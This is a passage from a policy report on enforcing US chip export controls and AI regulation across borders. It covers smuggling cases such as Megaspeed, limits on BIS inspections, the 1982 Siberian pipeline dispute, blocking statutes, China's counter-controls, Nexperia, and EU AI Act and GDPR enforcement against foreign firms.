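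Even the CNAS median is far below the 670,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese firms could reportedly rent, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the first covers a single year's smuggling and the second a total stock. A Chinese company that could lawfully use chips in Malaysia had less reason to pay a smuggler for them, so the November 2026 rule on rentals may have made smuggling more attractive.

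### Whom prosecutors can arrest

By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The table lists three cases by the defendants' location.

| Case | Goods | Defendants within reach | Defendants out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
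| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s sent through Malaysia, and attempts to send newer chips | Four men living in the United States | None in the original charges |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | A Texas businessman and his company, who pleaded guilty; two other men, whom agents arrested in the United States | None in the original charges |
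| New York, March and December 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers | Liaw, an American, who pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, who pleaded guilty | Ruei-Tsang Chang, a Taiwanese citizen; Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen |

The Florida and Texas cases probably reflect which people the government could find and arrest, so they are weak evidence that Americans do most of the smuggling. None of the Chinese buyers was among the defendants, although the schemes depended on them.

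Prosecutors added Shao to the New York case on 8 December 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that he financed the purchases, used his own companies as fronts and arranged the onward shipments. If they are right, he was more important to the scheme than the broker who has pleaded guilty. But Shao is believed to be in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. US authorities probably cannot arrest him there, just as Turkey could not have arrested Lieutenant Demons if the *Lotus* had sailed to Marseille instead of Constantinople.

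Charging a fugitive still has some use. Shao risks arrest if he travels to a country that extradites to the United States, and banks and suppliers now have a reason to avoid him. But the charges do not recover the servers, which are in China rather than Malaysia and presumably work just as well.

In the New York case, Super Micro assembled the servers in the United States, so the government can rely on territorial jurisdiction and does not need the foreign direct product rule. This is the strongest basis for jurisdiction to prescribe, but two of the four men charged are still free.

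### Megaspeed

The December charges also name Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power. In 2023 it split off from 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarises the New York Times' investigation. It soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under American sanctions.

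Later totals for Megaspeed's imports are higher. C4ADS gives $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports of more than $4.8 billion in two years. The company's main data centres are in Malaysia. Thairath Online, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed's imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand and that the company did not explain where the money came from.

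Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports two different allegations about these chips. Megaspeed may have let Chinese companies use them, or it may have re-exported them to China. Before November 2026, giving Chinese companies access was generally lawful if the chips stayed in Malaysia, but re-exporting them to China without a licence was a serious offence. Whether Megaspeed was a cloud company or part of a smuggling operation therefore depends largely on whether the servers are still installed in Malaysia.

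Prosecutors now say that some servers bought for Megaspeed and its customers went to China, and that those customers included companies with ties to the Chinese military, but they have not charged Megaspeed. The company says its business is lawful and that it cooperated with American inspections. It has also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but he promised to keep looking.

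The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs opened their own inquiry into the company, over false declarations about server purchases. On 24 June 2025 BIS agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Singapore, four months into its own inquiry, had not known of any American interest in the company until that visit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

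Singapore's police interviewed the chief executive the same day and impounded her passport, which the BIS agents had no power to do. In February 2026 the police concluded there was too little evidence to charge her over the declarations. They gave her a warning for supplying information she knew was inaccurate, returned her passport and barred her from returning to Singapore. Six other people remain under investigation, but none has been in Singapore since it began, so Singapore has the same difficulty with absent suspects as the United States.

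On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, the strongest US measure. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the six, Apex, belongs to Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. The listing makes it very hard for Megaspeed to get new American chips and parts, but it does not let anyone seize the billions of dollars' worth the company has already bought.

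### What BIS can do abroad

BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted outside the United States. In mid-2025 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Visiting agents and embassy staff help with end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. Together they make somewhat more than a thousand checks a year worldwide, across all controlled products.

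US officials need permission to carry out a check abroad. The Justice Department calls the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed an "enforcement action", while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it "voluntary". "Voluntary" is the better legal description, because Megaspeed could have refused the visit. The agents could ask questions and look at what the company showed them, but they could not have forced open a cabinet or taken away a hard drive.

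If a company or its government refuses a check, BIS can make future purchases harder. It keeps an Unverified List of companies whose honesty it could not confirm. Sellers cannot use licence exceptions to ship to a company on this list, and they must get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no licence. Since October 2022, BIS has also had a timetable for cases where a government prevents a check. After 60 days of delay, it may put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it may begin moving the company to the Entity List.

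The timetable had quick results in China, where the government had long delayed checks. By December 2022, BIS had completed enough of them to remove 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia still refused to allow checks. Chinese companies had much more American trade to lose, since Russia was already under heavy sanctions.

An inspector also needs the right to choose what to look at. Suppose a tenth of the servers in a data centre are dummies. If the inspector picks 30 at random and has them opened, the chance of missing every dummy is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. An inspector who is only allowed to walk past the racks could miss them all. If prosecutors are right, the dummies in the New York case were a way of passing inspections that did take place.

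A supplier can sometimes demand more from a buyer than a government can. According to Fortune, Huang has said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Nvidia could demand this without a warrant or treaty because Megaspeed wanted more chips.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to get round them. If a server maker, wary of American law, asks who will use its machines and the buyer answers falsely, the buyer may have committed fraud in Singapore. The offence carries up to twenty years in prison, the same maximum as a wilful breach of the American export statute.

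Singapore charged four people and four companies with such offences between February 2025 and July 2026. In November it charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That month, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around American controls.

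This gives the United States some of the enforcement it lacks, but only where somebody has broken Singapore's law. A company that honestly declares a shipment to Malaysia and later decides to send the goods on to China may not have lied in Singapore. Renting chips openly to a Chinese customer would not be fraud either.

Proving the lie can also require evidence from abroad. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said his government had traced servers to Malaysia but did not know whether they had stayed there, and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (Fortune, 2025). The ministry says that Super Micro, an American company, gave its police only limited cooperation, and Singapore could not get the records it wanted for its investigation into the diversion of American goods. The ministry raised this with American officials in July 2025 and several times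 from September, but by November 2026 it had received little help, possibly because American prosecutors were protecting their own case against Super Micro's co-founder.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice, under its Strategic Trade Act, to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. An unreported shipment of these chips from Malaysia to China therefore breaks Malaysian law too, and Malaysian customs officers can stop it. The rule does not forbid Chinese customers from using the chips inside Malaysia.

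Malaysia's government is also best placed to settle the main question about Megaspeed, because it can send officials into the data centres to count the servers. In November 2026 it began investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported its imports. American officials had suspected the company since 2024.

### Would more staff and money fix it?

The figures support the argument for a larger BIS. The bureau's 2025 budget was about $190 million, less than 8% of the value of the servers in the New York case. Its one officer for Southeast Asia could not keep track of billions of dollars' worth of chips there. More officers could visit more sites, and repeat visits would make it riskier to use dummy servers. With more staff, investigators might also have told Singapore sooner that they were looking into Megaspeed.

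Several of the delays had causes other than a lack of money. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without an officer in Malaysia, but it did so only seventeen months after the June 2025 visit. This was the first addition to the list since October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). A pause of over a year looks more like a policy decision than a shortage of staff, and it coincided with the trade truce with China. Prosecutors may also have wanted to avoid alerting suspects, though Megaspeed had known of the American inquiry since the visit.

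Commercial pressure also works against enforcement. Super Micro's compliance department put a hold on Megaspeed in early 2025. According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Liaw then asked the broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and texted Shao to thank him for "bringing big business". If that is true, the company's safeguard worked until a senior colleague bypassed it. A seller can earn more from one such order than from years of careful compliance, though larger fines and more arrests would make such orders less tempting.

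The argument for more staff is strongest in Singapore and Malaysia, where the governments allow checks and can act on what inspectors find. Chips also pass through both countries on the way to China, so an extra officer there could prevent some diversions. Once the chips are in China, extra officers could do little without the Chinese government's permission, and remote location checks would at most show where the chips had gone. More funding can therefore reduce diversion a good deal, but it gives BIS no new power over buyers, who can keep looking for other routes as long as getting chips into China is worth the trouble.

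## What happens when another government refuses to help, or orders the opposite?

In 1982 the United States ordered European manufacturers to stop supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but their own governments told them to continue. The manufacturers kept shipping, and the United States withdrew the order within five months.

### The Siberian pipeline

The Soviet Union planned a pipeline of more than 3,000 miles to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe by 1984. The compressors that would push the gas along needed turbines designed by General Electric. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy held licences to build these turbines with General Electric's rotors. AEG-Kanis had a contract worth $265 million, and its parent company was close to bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982).

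President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the pipeline in December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying rotors, but a French licensee, Alsthom-Atlantique, could still make them. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The extension applied even to technology that had been free of controls when the licensee acquired it (Voetelink 2022).

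The administration argued that the licensees had consented. Since the early 1950s, American technology licences had included a clause in which the buyer agreed to follow American rules on sales to third countries.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, replied that August in its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982). It argued that the United States could not rely on territory, because the sales took place in Europe, or on nationality, because a company takes its nationality from its place of incorporation and registered office, and "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The Community also rejected the protective principle, because Reagan had used the foreign policy section of the American export statute, not the national security section. It saw no direct and substantial effect in the United States from selling turbines to the Soviet Union.

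On the contract clause, the Community argued that a company cannot sign away its government's right to object. This seems right. The clause might have let General Electric sue a licensee for breach, but it is much harder to see how a private promise could let the American government punish the licensee for a sale that was lawful in Europe. The Community also pointed out that the United States forbade its own companies to take part in other countries' boycotts. The American government would probably not have accepted a similar European rule.

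European governments then gave orders of their own. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid several firms from complying with the American controls, as Hansard's *Siberian Pipeline Project* (1982) records. France ordered the French subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser Industries to make and ship its compressors. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) reported the French order and praised the Americans for not backing down.

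The United States punished the firms that shipped. It banned Dresser's subsidiary and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from buying any American goods or services. NZPA-Reuter's *Soft line on U.K. firm urged* reports that by then two members of Reagan's cabinet were urging a lighter penalty for John Brown, covering only oil and gas technology. The Commerce Department later limited Dresser's penalty to oil and gas technology too.

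#### The Sensor judgment

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, did obey Washington, and its customer took it to court. Sensor had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones for delivery to the Soviet Union (Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*). Geophones pick up vibrations in the ground and help to locate oil and gas. Sensor then refused to deliver, citing the American embargo.

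On 17 September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. Dutch law governed the contract, but the judge accepted that a Dutch court might sometimes have to take account of a foreign prohibition. He therefore asked whether international law allowed the United States to impose this one, and he went through the possible grounds much as the Community had.

Having an American parent did not make Sensor an American company, particularly since a 1956 treaty between the United States and the Netherlands gave a company the nationality of the state where it was incorporated. The embargo served foreign policy, and the judge did not regard that as a security interest covered by the protective principle. A Dutch company's sale to a French one, for use in the Soviet Union, had no direct effect on American territory.

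The judgment bound only the parties, but it put Sensor in a position many firms have since feared. Sensor risked American penalties if it delivered, and a Dutch court could make it pay if it refused. The Dutch court could reach the company, its stock and its bank accounts.

#### How the dispute ended

Reagan lifted the measures on 13 November 1982 and said the decision resulted from an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. That same day he noted in his diary a Reuters report that France had repudiated the agreement (Reagan, 1982, *Diary Entry*). The pipeline began carrying gas to Western Europe in 1984.

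The American penalties did hurt John Brown. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, called them "heavy penalties" when she welcomed their end (Hansard (1982)). But she had promised the company compensation if the Soviet deal fell through, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. A firm can defy a foreign government more easily when its own government orders it to and offers to cover the loss.

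Voetelink suggests that the defeat is why later American rules of this kind cite national security so consistently.

### Blocking statutes

Britain's 1980 Act is a blocking statute, a law that forbids or discourages compliance with another state's extraterritorial rules. Such laws usually prohibit local firms from obeying the foreign rule, stop local courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on it, and let firms harmed by the rule recover their losses from whoever caused them.

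The European Union adopted its own blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. A European company that wants to obey one of these laws may ask the European Commission for permission, which it can get by showing that disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or the Union's.

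The statute had its main test in 2018, when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The Union added those sanctions to the statute's annex, which made it illegal for European firms to leave Iran in order to comply with them, but many left anyway. The French oil company Total, which had explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, gave up a large Iranian gas project. Losing those banks would have cost it far more than any European fine, the maximum for which in Germany, for example, is €500,000.

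Public enforcement has been rare. In the best-known case, Austria opened proceedings in 2007 against the bank BAWAG, which had closed about a hundred Cuban customers' accounts before an American firm bought it. The bank obtained American permission to restore the accounts, and Austria dropped the case.

Private lawsuits have done a little more. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earns about half of its revenue in the United States, cancelled the contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a customer can use the blocking statute to challenge such a cancellation. A company doesn't normally have to give a reason for ending a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. It can therefore still end the contract if it can document a credible commercial reason.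 The court also told national judges to consider how much the company would lose by violating the sanctions.

The EU blocking statute does not cover the American chip controls, because its annex does not list the EAR. A Dutch company that refuses to sell a machine to a Chinese factory because BIS forbids the sale does not break any European blocking law.

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021 that let it order Chinese companies not to comply with a foreign measure that unjustifiably restricts their trade with third countries. It issued no such order in the first four years. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader. It forbids any organisation to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and it lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. Few are known to have sued.

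China has been more willing to punish companies directly through its Unreliable Entity List. In February 2025 it listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing the company of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. American law bans imports of that cotton unless the importer can show that it was produced without forced labour, so China punished PVH for conduct that American law almost required.

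A blocking order can still help a firm that wants to keep trading, because the firm can tell American officials that its own government left it no choice. Officials don't have to accept that excuse, but in 1982 it shifted their dispute from John Brown to the British government.

### China adopts the same tools

China objected for years to American controls on foreign-made goods but has since written similar ones. In 2020 President Xi Jinping told a party commission, "We must tighten international production chains' dependence on China", to deter foreigners from cutting off China's supplies (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, Center for Strategic and International Studies). In late 2024 China adopted a regulation with its own version of the Entity List. Its Article 49 lets the commerce ministry control goods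 that foreigners make abroad with Chinese technology, much as the foreign direct product rule does for the United States.

The ministry used this power on 9 October 2025 to issue rules on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Under the rules, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A Japanese machine worth $1 million would reach that limit with $1,000 of these materials. The usual American limit for controlled parts is 25%.

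The rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if they contained no Chinese metal. China planned to examine applications case by case when the materials were for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

A chip factory in Taiwan or a toolmaker in the Netherlands would have had the same reason to obey Beijing as TSMC had to obey Washington in 2020. It owed China no allegiance but could not easily replace what China supplied. The European Community's 1982 objections to American export controls would also have applied to the Chinese rules, but the United States was in a poor position to raise them because its own rules had prompted them.

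China never fully applied the rules, and it used the part covering foreign-made goods to bargain with the United States before any foreign company had to obey it. That part was due to start on 1 December 2025, but on 7 November, after a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, the ministry suspended it until 10 November 2026. In return, the United States suspended the extension of its Entity List to companies owned by listed firms.

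#### The draft on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

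The American order on Fable and Mythos treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export. China has taken the opposite view, which suits Chinese developers because they want foreign customers.

Under the draft, the Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia would probably need a Chinese licence to copy its model's weights to the Malaysian data centre, if the model is on the restricted list and the tenant has not published the weights. The operator might need an American licence for the chips that run the model. Malaysia requires neither licence, but it could close the site.

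China has used this kind of control against a company before. In August 2020, when the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app, China added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household appliances, not AI chips, but few companies have received such directly conflicting orders. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, makes many of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, and does about 70% of its packaging in Dongguan, in southern China. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024.

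In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to escape the restrictions on its owner. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones, which included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take the power to block the company's major decisions. He said that Zhang was moving technology and assets out of Europe, and denied acting for Washington. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang within days.

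China responded on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese unit to export its products. The unit then told its employees that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. In late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the unit, saying it had not paid. Honda cut car production in North America because it could not get enough chips.

Neither government could run the whole company. The Netherlands had authority over the headquarters and could change its managers, but the new managers could not make the Dongguan plant package chips. China controlled that plant but not the supply of wafers from Europe. In November China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. Zhang stayed suspended, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of the company's management.

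American law started part of the Nexperia dispute, but the United States had the least influence on the outcome. The Entity List could cut Nexperia off from American goods, but the shortage resulted from a Chinese order covering a plant in China.

### Can the allies match American controls?

When a foreign government agrees with an American control, it can use its own customs officers and courts to enforce the control much better than BIS can. But one government's agreement is not enough if other countries will make the sale. In 1962 the United States asked its allies not to sell large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany stopped three of its steelmakers from fulfilling their contracts, but Britain, Italy, Japan and Sweden kept selling, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline slightly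 late.

Allen and Goldston found in March 2025 that most American allies could already require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines, even when the international control lists did not cover them. Allied governments have sometimes said that they lack the legal power to copy the American chip controls, which the pair found only partly true. The table gives Allen and Goldston's findings, with Taiwan's entry updated for a later change.

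| Government | Power to control chips or chipmaking tools beyond the international lists | Power to restrict named companies |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes; used for chipmaking machines since 2023 | Only through EU sanctions |
| Germany | Yes; used for some chipmaking equipment since July 2024 | Only through EU sanctions |
| Japan | Yes; used for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 | Yes, mainly for companies linked to weapons of mass destruction |
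| South Korea | Probably, since August 2024, if a group of other countries has the same control | Only under United Nations sanctions |
| Taiwan | Yes; used for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment bound for China | Yes; has covered Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC since June 2025 |

When Allen and Goldston wrote, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name as the United States had. Taiwan has since done so by listing Huawei and SMIC. A Taiwanese company now needs Taiwan's permission to supply either of them with controlled goods, and in many cases it needs US permission too.

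In September 2025 the European Commission added some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the EU's export control list, which binds all member states, after Russia had blocked their addition to an international list. But national governments still decide on the licences, and as Allen and Goldston point out, a government can approve every application. Japan's 2023 controls, unlike those of the United States, did not include a presumption that licences would be refused.

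Allies also have narrower powers over services than the United States does. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help make certain advanced chips in China, but a Dutch or Japanese engineer could generally still do the work. Allied law mostly restricts services connected with weapons of mass destruction or, in some countries, military use. These restrictions would presumably not cover an ordinary rental of AI chips in Amsterdam to a company from Shanghai, although BIS could still control the chips.

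None of the allies had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule in 2025. Japan's lack of such a rule was a disadvantage in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved some production to their subsidiaries there, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Chemicals made in South Korea were not exported from Japan, so the licence requirement did not apply to them. Allen and Goldston want allies to close such gaps with rules like the American one. That might make the allies' controls more effective, but European governments would have to defend a kind of jurisdiction that the European Community called unlawful in 1982.

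#### Power and willingness

Allen and Goldston treat legal authority as one of three requirements, along with enforcement staff and political will. Allied officials told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, their governments imposed restrictions they had previously thought would need new legislation. The governments had become willing to read existing law more broadly.

Governments asked to help may hesitate because China buys a great deal of what their companies make and can retaliate. It bought about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in the first nine months of 2024. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone else who would strengthen those forces. It also warned companies in other countries not to pass such goods on.

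Controls are less effective when another government is slow to impose them, because buyers can stock up first. Japan and the Netherlands announced their restrictions on chipmaking machines in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Buyers in China used the notice to buy more, and the country's imports of such equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from Japan and the Netherlands.

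### Which order a firm obeys

An American control is most secure when the other government adopts it. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, needs a Dutch licence to export them, so the Netherlands can stop a shipment without help from Washington. But the Dutch government can also change its policy.

Without that agreement, the control depends on what the firm would lose by obeying and by refusing. TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer in 2020 because it needed American equipment and Taiwan did not order it to keep selling. John Brown also depended on American technology, but Britain ordered it to deliver. European law forbade Total to obey Washington, yet Total left Iran because its government would not, or could not, make staying worthwhile. A foreign government's disapproval therefore has little effect unless that government is ready to punish the firm for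 obeying or protect it from the consequences of refusing.

China can do more of this than Europe did, because it can threaten a firm's supplies as well as its sales. But its orders also work only on firms with something to lose in China. Suppose the Singaporean operator evicts its Chinese-owned tenant to keep receiving American chips. The tenant's parent could sue in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and might well win. The operator has to take that risk seriously if it has customers or property in China, but if everything it owns is in Singapore and Malaysia, it can probably ignore the judgment, much as the tenant's parent in China can ignore an American court's judgment.

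## Can a developer escape AI regulation by being, or moving, abroad?

The Chinese-owned tenant of the Malaysian data centre sells its model to customers in Europe. European law on AI developers applies to it even though it has no office, staff or bank account there.

That law is the EU AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions on uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 2 covers any provider (roughly, a company that develops an AI system or model and offers it under its own name) that places a system or model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies that sell nothing in Europe, if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". Without that clause, a bank in Paris could have a contractor abroad score its loan applications with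 a system that breaks the European rules.

The reach of the clause on outputs is unclear. The Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the Union, but Article 2 does not mention intention. If a consultant in Brazil uses AI to write a report for a Brazilian client, and the client forwards the report to Brussels, the consultant may or may not come under the Act.

The law firm Cooley writes in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* that the EU AI Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. A developer that trains a model in Malaysia, uses it only for its own research and never offers it to Europeans is outside the Act, however dangerous the model. The Act also excludes any system that its makers and users intend exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The United States controls chips largely because of such purposes,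 so its export controls and the Act deal with rather different dangers.

### A representative, fines and a new timetable

A foreign provider of a high-risk system or a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the Union before it starts selling there. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the authorities' questions, and must resign if it thinks the provider is breaking the Act. This gives the regulator a contact within the Union. But the fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, and a small firm hired as its representative could not afford them anyway.

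Developers of open-weight models need no representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train V3, by the estimate given earlier, which is a third of that threshold. A developer could probably publish a model trained with that much computation in Europe without appointing a representative.

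The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models. The higher figure applies to large companies. The European Commission can also demand that a developer restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market.

An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The table shows them beside the dates that did not change.

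| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Original banned practices | 2 February 2025, with fines from 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Two additional banned practices | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

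The Commission has therefore had the power to fine a model's developer only since August 2026. European regulators have been trying for much longer to enforce other laws against companies with no presence in Europe.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media and built a search engine for them, which it sells mainly to police forces. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, for a total of €90.5 million.

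The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that Clearview has no establishment in the EU and has not paid its fines, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that three years after the Italian decision, a member of Italy's data protection authority was still working with American officials to notify Clearview of it. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch fine "unenforceable" (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)), and it apparently remains uncollected.

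Clearview challenged the £7.5 million fine that the UK's Information Commissioner imposed in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and government bodies. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) announced that a higher tribunal had reversed that decision in October 2025 and that Clearview had permission to appeal again. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) notes that the higher tribunal confirmed the Commissioner's jurisdiction without deciding whether the fine should stand. Britain had therefore still not collected the fine after more than three years of litigation.

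A regulator in this position can still act against the company's users in its own country. The Dutch authority warned companies in the Netherlands that they may not use Clearview's service. Sweden's regulator had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using it. Such measures can close the European market to the company, but they cannot remove anyone's face from the database.

The company's managers are another target. The Dutch regulator threatened further penalties of more than €5 million and considered holding executives personally liable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. In October 2025, Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection breaches are crimes, though a conviction would mainly affect managers who want to visit Europe.

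People in Illinois obtained more from Clearview than five European governments did. They sued under a state biometric data law, and in 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave them a claim to 23% of the company, a stake the parties estimated was worth about $52 million.

### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italian users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

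By then the DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Both companies have European subsidiaries and substantial European revenue, so their stores are a convenient place to enforce an order against a developer in Hangzhou. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner also tried to act through the app stores by reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy could still download them or use a copy run by an American cloud company.

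Two other Italian cases suggest that developers care more about keeping their customers than about arguing that the law does not reach them abroad. In March 2023 the same authority ordered OpenAI, which had no European office at the time, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy, made changes to satisfy the authority, and restored the service within about a month. DeepSeek itself later gave way to Italy's competition authority, which complained that the company did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek offered binding commitments to improve its warnings.

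The AI Act gives national authorities a similar power to act through intermediaries. It applies the EU's general law on product safety checks to AI systems, and that law lets an authority have intermediaries restrict access to a website when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works.

### 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has the clearest figures on how often companies pay fines from a country where they have no presence. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires services with British users to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Although the law is not about AI developers, it covers foreign companies on much the same basis as the AI Act, and Ofcom has used it against several with no presence in Britain.

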